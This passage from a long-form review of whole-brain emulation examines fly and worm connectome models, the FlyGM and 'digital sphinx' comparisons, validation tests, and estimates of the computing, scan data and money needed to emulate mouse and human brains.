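If electron microscopy does not show a cell's electrical properties, a modeller may be able to infer them from what the circuit does, which offers a way round a difficulty with premise 3. This worked here because biologists already knew that the circuit detects motion. For most of the brain, nobody can state the task so precisely. Training also finds values that let the model do the task well, and these may differ from those of a particular fly. The 50 versions performed similarly with different settings, much as the simulated lobster circuits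 did.

### What controls Eon's fly

A simulated body makes a brain model look much more convincing, but the brain model may contribute little to the body's movements. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company made its video of a fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon built the fly mostly from published parts.

| Part | Source |
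|---|---|
| Brain | The point neuron model of Shiu and colleagues |
| Visual system | The network of Lappalainen and colleagues |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Senses | Taste cues and imaginary dust activate sensory neurons that earlier experiments had identified |
| Commands to the body | A few of the brain's output neurons, with effects that the team set by hand |
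| Leg movements | Existing controllers, slightly modified, which learned to imitate walking flies |

The program passes signals between the simulated brain and body every 15 milliseconds. Two pairs of output neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly. Another type sets its forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and many work in groups. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

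The comparison is fair for a demonstration, but it also shows that the walking reveals little about the brain model. The connectome helps determine when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats. The trained controllers coordinate its six legs and would produce a natural gait for any brain model that sent a suitable speed and direction. The company calls the visual signals somewhat "decorative", because they hardly affect what the fly does. Feeding and cleaning depend on the wiring, but Shiu and colleagues had already simulated the brain's part in both without a body.

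Eon Systems acknowledges most of these limits. It says in its post that plasticity, hormones and internal states are largely missing, and that the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Philip Shiu, who now works for the company, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

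### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual system study, says that a random network connected to the body in this way might also make it walk. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) combines the wiring of a worm with the body of a fly. A fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

They joined the two as follows:

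1. They built a network from the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on transmitters.
2. They took 148 signals about the position and movement of the fly's body and fed random mixtures of them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
3. They passed the activity of the worm's motor neurons to an artificial neural network, which controlled 42 actuators in the fly's legs.
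4. They trained only this last network, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. The reward depended on how closely the legs followed the movements of real flies.

The combined animal walked very realistically, with its legs in step and its joints moving through much the same angles as a fly's. Yet the worm has no legs, and its neurons had no biological connection to the signals they received. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the worm's wiring merely supplied a varied mixture of changing signals that the trained network could use to produce the movements. They expected a randomly connected network to do equally well.

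They did not test that expectation. One of the three reviewers whose comments eLife published asked them to do so by shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with random ones. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have used real rhythms in the worm's circuits. A third suspected that the method would work less well for non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The reviewers did not dispute that a wrong brain could produce convincing walking.

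Bayes' rule shows why convincing walking is weak evidence for a brain model:

odds after seeing it walk = odds before × P(walks if the model is faithful) / P(walks if it is not)

If a faithful model would walk 95 per cent of the time and an unfaithful one 90 per cent (invented figures), seeing a model walk raises the odds that it is faithful by a factor of only 1.06. Training a flexible network between the brain and the legs makes even an unfaithful model likely to walk, because the training continues until the legs move properly. By contrast, the shuffled version of Shiu's fly brain activated MN9 in only 1 per cent of simulations, so the unshuffled version's success is much stronger evidence that the connection strengths matter.

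This weakness is common in popular demonstrations. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several that spread online after the release of the male fly's connectome. In one, a virtual fly played a rhythm game, but its creator said it had been trained too heavily on a single song and could not play others. In other demonstrations, a flexible trained program produced most of the behavior, and the connectome was, in Mineault's words, "beside the point".

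### Real wiring against scrambled wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the digital sphinx. A simulated fly performed better when controlled by a real fly's wiring than by scrambled wiring. Each neuron in the model, FlyGM, has a state of 32 numbers. At each step, the program adds up the states of the neurons that connect to a given neuron, weighted by the number of synapses, and a small trained network turns this sum into that neuron's new state. Each neuron also has its own trained values, which stand in for properties that the connectome does not show. Trained networks connect the sensory signals to the brain and the brain to the legs.

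Jin and colleagues trained FlyGM to copy an existing controller and then to improve by trial and error. They trained three other networks the same way. The rewired network kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but changed which neurons it connected to. The random network had only the same total numbers of neurons and connections. The third was an ordinary artificial neural network with no connectome. The table shows how far, in degrees, the fly's body turned away from its target direction.

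| Network | Walking straight, 3 cm/s | Turning sharply, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rewired | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The two studies are consistent. *The digital sphinx* showed that wiring from the wrong animal can produce convincing walking, and in the FlyGM study the rewired network could also walk and turn. The FlyGM study also compared the rewired network with the true wiring, which learned faster and ended with smaller errors. Brunton and colleagues never compared the worm's wiring with the fly's, so they cannot say whether the fly's would have been better.

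FlyGM's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because its connections varied in strength and those in the rewired and random networks did not. When Jin and colleagues gave every connection in FlyGM the same strength, its error in sharp turns rose to 11.0 degrees, removing about half of its lead over the rewired network. When they also removed each cell's own trained values, the error rose to 13.2 degrees and the lead almost disappeared. On straight walking, this reduced version's error was 6.6 degrees, still lower than the rewired network's.

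Better walking also does not make FlyGM a faithful model of the fly. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, in line with earlier experiments. About 24 per cent of the fly's neurons probably release glutamate. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory in their own model, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding. FlyGM may therefore treat a large share of its neurons as excitatory when they are inhibitory, and still walk well because its trained parts can compensate.

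The true wiring may help because it contains local clusters and short routes between related cells. Scrambling a neuron's partners destroys these features, and a network that keeps them might learn faster whichever animal it came from. Jin and colleagues could test this with a network that kept the clusters but scrambled the connections inside them.

### The nerve cord and the body

FlyGM and Eon's model both rely on a map of only the fly's brain. The motor neurons that move a fly's legs are in its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, so both models need trained networks or controllers in place of the cord. The cord can do a great deal without the brain. A headless fly can still stand, and it will groom itself if something touches its bristles.

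Alexander Bates, Jasper Phelps and colleagues have mapped the brain and nerve cord of one female fly together, which lets researchers follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons and back. They found that sensory cells in a body part generally have the strongest influence on the cells that control that part. A leg's motor neurons, for example, depend heavily on signals from that leg. Longer connections between the brain and cord link and coordinate these local loops.

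This is a reason to simulate a fly's nerve cord along with its brain, at least for anyone who wants to reproduce its movements. It is also a reason to simulate the body, because the local loops need signals from moving legs. In the digital sphinx, the activity of the worm's neurons followed the rhythm of the steps largely because the fly's body kept sending rhythmic signals back. Someone looking at a recording of such activity could conclude that the brain was producing the rhythm when much of it came from the body.

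These findings don't require a real body or a model of every organ. Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of brain-centredness allows for some parts of the body, and in the fly, walking depends on the nerve cord, the muscles, the joints and the sensors that detect their position. Existing body models simplify all of these. Brunton and colleagues add that researchers still have to work out which muscles and sensors thousands of the fly's motor and sensory neurons connect to. Taste reactions need much less modelling. Shiu and colleagues could use the firing of one motor neuron to predict whether a fly would extend its proboscis, without simulating a body.

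The combined maps could also let modellers replace the trained parts. In 2025, Sarah Pugliese and colleagues used simulations of the nerve cord's wiring to look for the circuit that generates the rhythm of walking. If a model of the cord could coordinate six legs without being trained to, its walking would be much better evidence than the digital sphinx's.

### Tests that could expose a wrong model

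A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how anyone could have recognised that the model was meaningless without knowing in advance that its brain came from a worm. One way is to silence a neuron that living flies need for turning, without retraining any part of the model. A faithful model should then turn badly in the same way as a fly with that neuron silenced. In the sphinx, silencing a worm neuron might disturb the walk, but there would be no reason for the change to match anything seen in a fly.

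Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on flies' reactions to water. Their model predicted that silencing any of six cell types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis, and silencing five of them did. It predicted no effect for another five, and was right about four. The sample is small, but the model was right about nine of 11 cell types, while giving the same answer every time would have been right about six at most.

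Modellers can also hold back the results of some experiments and test whether a model predicts them. For example, they could fit a worm model to the signalling atlas's data for half of the stimulated neurons, then predict the responses to stimulating the other half. This is harder than predicting the next moment of a recording, because activity usually changes little within a second. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standard tests, and they want such tests to cover activity, behaviour in a simulated body and responses to controlled disturbances.

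In 2025, Linssen and Koene suggested testing what a model can leave out by removing one component at a time. A researcher would start with a detailed model that works, take out the neuropeptides, put them back, take out the gap junctions, and so on, checking the behaviour after each removal. Any trained parts should stay fixed, because retraining them could hide the loss. Retraining would instead test whether something else could take over the missing component's role.

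Removing components one at a time can miss those that back each other up. If either of two signals is enough to stop a fly from feeding, the model will behave normally until both are removed. Testing 20 components one at a time takes 20 runs, but testing every pair takes another 190. Strong stimulation can also hide the effect of a removal, as it did in Shiu's model, where silencing a single neuron usually had the greatest effect when the sugar-sensing neurons fired slowly. A component that seems unnecessary when a fly tastes concentrated sugar should therefore be tested again with a weak solution before anyone leaves it out.

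## How much computing and data each level of detail needs

A single modern GPU, the type of chip used to train AI systems, has enough speed and memory to simulate a worm's or a fly's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The cost of computing becomes a serious obstacle only for mammals. Whether simulating a mammal's brain is affordable (premise 5) depends mainly on what the model leaves out.

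### The roadmap's estimates from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and processing speed each level of detail needs by counting the things a model of a human brain would represent at that level. They calculated memory by multiplying this count by the bytes each thing needs. They calculated processing speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), by multiplying the count by the number of arithmetic operations in an update and the number of updates per second. This is the speed a simulation needs to run as fast as a living brain.

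A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, an exabyte is a thousand petabytes and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. The last column of the table shows when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. They based the earlier year on the trend for supercomputers and the later year on the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What they counted | Memory | FLOP/s | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
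| 3. Analog network population model | 10¹³ connections | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10 petabytes | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 metabolites each | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10¹⁶ compartments with 1,000 proteins and metabolites each | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
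| 8. States of protein complexes | The same, with 10 states per protein | 100 exabytes | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | The same, with 100 states or locations per protein | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 310,000 zettabytes | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable". The processing figure for level 4 doesn't match its inputs, since 10¹⁵ connections times 10 operations times 1,000 updates a second is 10¹⁹. The printed 10¹⁸ would be right for 10¹⁴ connections, Zador's estimate for the human brain.

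Supercomputers are now, in theory, powerful enough for a level 4 simulation. El Capitan, an American machine, runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives specifications for LineShine, a Chinese machine, that imply a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 13 petabytes of memory. LineShine could hold a level 5 model in memory, but running it at the speed of a living brain would take about 3,700 such machines.

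For a project with a $1 billion budget, the roadmap's method moves the dates for level 4 to between 2008 and 2023. A supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark in 2022, and machines of this class typically cost about $600 million. The 2023 forecast was therefore about right, while the 2008 forecast was more than a decade too early.

Leaving out metabolism, by simulating at level 5 instead of level 6, could reduce memory by a factor of 100 and processing by a factor of 1,000. A factor of ten in the processing arises only because Sandberg and Bostrom counted operations per compartment at level 5 and per variable at level 6. A modeller can usually include just part of metabolism. The tadpole simulation reproduced the effect of ion pumps with one extra variable per cell, the sodium concentration. Adding one variable to the ten in each level 5 compartment would increase memory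 by only 10 per cent.

### An estimate from one mouse neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues give much lower figures. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million FLOP/s and 15 kilobytes if it is modeled as a point, or 4 million FLOP/s and 30 kilobytes if it has five compartments. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the totals for a whole brain.

| | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons at the same rates |
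|---|---|---|
| Processing | 0.02 to 0.3 petaFLOP/s | 26 to 340 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

Even the highest human figure is about an eighth of LineShine's peak speed. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is about 30,000 times higher than that human figure, although both are for neurons divided into compartments. Most of the gap comes from the number of compartments, since the roadmap assumes 10,000 per neuron.

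The estimates also differ in how often the program updates each synapse. A mammalian neuron can have 8,000 synapses or more, and simulations often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. Updating every synapse at every step would take at least 80 million operations a second for one such neuron, 20 times the highest figure in the 2025 report. The low figures therefore seem to assume an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to reduce the computation needed by a few orders of magnitude, but by less in densely connected networks where neurons fire often.

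Human neurons may take more computing and memory to simulate than mouse neurons. Pyramidal cells in the human cortex have longer dendrites, so they may need more compartments and have more synapses to store. If the average human neuron had three times as many synapses as a mouse neuron, a simulation might need 4 to 8 petabytes. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

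The 2025 estimates leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so the simulated person could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, and that simulating surroundings that convince all the senses would take several times that. Together, these would add a few per cent to the lowest estimate for a human brain.

### Why memory and communication run out first

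One of the newest GPUs can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to eight of them. Chip makers have improved arithmetic much faster than the movement of data. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The total increases are about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

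This imbalance affects brain simulations more than it affects most programs. When a neuron spikes, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses and may do little more than one addition for each. The data for the receiving neurons is scattered through memory, and much of it is on other chips.

Feng and colleagues measured this traffic in their simulator, CerebroSim. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed with messages of around 8 kilobytes. Sent separately, messages this short would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. On average, each process also had to send messages to about 19,000 others.

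The researchers reduced the problem by using the time spikes take to travel through the brain. The average delay in their model was 76 steps, so the program could hold back less urgent spikes and bundle them with others going the same way. The whole simulation ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than with the usual communication method. Even so, CerebroSim's largest run sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors it used, so a supercomputer's advertised speed is a poor guide to how large a brain it can simulate.

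### The largest runs so far

Several groups have simulated networks close to the size of a mammal's brain, or of a large part of one.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Computing time for one second of activity | What was not biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment model | About 32 seconds | Wiring generated from statistics; no learning or neuromodulators |
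| Fudan University's Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neuron | One to two minutes | Wiring estimated from brain scans, with no record of individual synapses |
| Jülich Research Centre and partners, 2025 | About 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point neuron | About 15 seconds, in a smaller model of monkey cortex | Random wiring |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neuron | Not reported | Mostly random wiring; no learning |

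The mouse simulation has the most detailed neurons. Rin Kuriyama, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. It would have to run 32 times faster to simulate the brain in real time, which would take about 26 billion FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is within a factor of five of the roadmap's estimate for level 5, but more than 6,000 times the highest human figure based on the 2025 report.

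The comparison is rough, because better software could reduce the computing needed and cortical neurons are more complex than most of those in the cerebellum. But it shows how much the computing needed depends on how finely the dendrites are modelled. Existing supercomputers may be fast enough for a human brain if five compartments per neuron are enough. Simulating neurons as detailed as those in the Fugaku run would take about 800 machines like LineShine, even if each ran at its peak speed.

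Jülich's figures for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (able to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), are projections. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) predicts that its method could reach 20 billion neurons, slightly more than a human cortex has, and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER. The team's simulations used up to 1,024 GPUs on another machine. To estimate the needs of larger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the wiring without running the network. This tests memory and construction time, but not how well thousands of GPUs would exchange spikes.

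CerebroSim has since reached 100 trillion synapses in an actual run. Its main computation took about 49 minutes, but its speed can't be compared with the others' without knowing how much brain activity that computation covered.

### A simulation the size of a brain

Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, distinguishes a brain-sized simulation from a simulation of a brain. A model can have the right number of neurons and synapses while the connections, their strengths and the properties of the cells are wrong. Nobody has measured these for the whole brain of any mammal.

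For CerebroSim, for example, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each should have and how strongly each pair of blocks connects. That gives at most 400 million connection values, or one for every 250,000 synapses. Within the limits set by these estimates, the program wires neurons at random and draws the strengths and delays of their connections from normal distributions. The model would not meet the 2025 survey's definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires wiring from a synapse-level connectome.

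The researchers simulated a healthy brain and one with epilepsy, and described differences in the firing of 5,638 neurons from one region. They did not compare these neurons with recordings from people, and they acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans.

Random wiring can also greatly reduce the memory a model needs. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so a program can recreate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron spikes instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, this reduced CerebroSim's memory use to about a third of what it needed when it stored the synapses in its most compact format.

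Eugene Izhikevich used a similar method in 2005 to simulate 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method poorly suited to emulation. A scanned brain's connections don't come from a seed, so the computer has to store them, and learning then changes their strengths. The human-scale runs show that computers can handle the spikes of 86 billion point neurons, but a copy of a particular brain would therefore need more memory than a random network of the same size.

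### How much data a scan produces

Researchers generally need images with 10 to 20 nanometre resolution to identify synapses reliably. At 10 nanometres, an image of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At two bytes per voxel, that is 1 exabyte of data. A human brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Voxels 20 nanometres wide would reduce both figures eightfold, but could make the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, harder to trace.

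Recent compression methods shrink images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons, which would reduce the human scan to about 16 to 22 exabytes. The finished model at the roadmap's level 4 takes 8 petabytes, about 300,000 times less than the uncompressed images. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect the first projects to keep most of the raw data, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

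The largest human sample scanned at this resolution is about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another. The larger value is correct for a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres. The smaller is probably a fraction, one part in a million, mistakenly written as a percentage. Researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

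Imaging is slow as well as data-intensive. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 parts and image an average of about 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. Twenty of them would need four years to scan a mouse brain. About 190,000 would be needed to scan a human brain in one year at the same speed.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

Cost estimates for a complete mouse connectome have fallen quickly. A 2023 report for Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated that just checking and correcting the traced neurons could cost more than $1 billion. According to a later claim, the whole project could take five years and cost about $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron.

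This would require costs to fall far below recent levels. Checking the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours of human work, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Better images might reduce this to about $80. In 2025, Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that their AI system, PATHFINDER, made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that cut the $400 to about $5, checking 70 million neurons would cost around $330 million. The average cost per neuron could be lower, since pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace. Other researchers still have to confirm that PATHFINDER works as well on different kinds of images.

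A $100 million connectome is plausible only if imaging costs fall at least sevenfold, in addition to the savings on checking. Running one advanced electron microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so running 20 of them for four years would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. At today's hourly rates, imaging a human brain would cost more than $1.6 trillion.

### What molecular labels add

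Expansion microscopy could lower the cost of imaging and capture information that electron microscopy misses. In 2025, Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used it in a method they called LICONN to trace neurons in mouse brain tissue with a standard light microscope. They labelled excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the same images, and could also locate gap junctions between astrocytes.

The method is still slow. Imaging 0.001 cubic millimetres took 6.5 hours, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. About 90 microscopes could finish in four years, and they would cost much less than the electron microscopes. Faster light microscopes could shorten the time further.

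Each additional label adds another set of images, so the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of labels. With 30 labels, a mouse brain would produce 30 exabytes and a human brain 60 to 84 zettabytes before compression. One estimate put the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Tavakoli's team trained a program to predict the locations of synaptic proteins from tissue structure alone, which might reduce the number of labels needed. Its predictions were accurate on images it had not seen, but these proteins mark synapses, and a modeller would also need data on the ion channels and receptors that determine how a cell responds.

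Labels can also make neurons easier to trace. Barcoding uses viruses to give neurons different combinations of proteins, so that a computer can match pieces of the same cell even where part of the tissue is missing. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 34 million combinations. In a human brain, more than 2,000 neurons would share each combination, but only about 10 million neurons would have the same one as a cell they connect to. The cells' positions could resolve many of these cases. Getting the proteins into enough cells is a greater difficulty, since one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.
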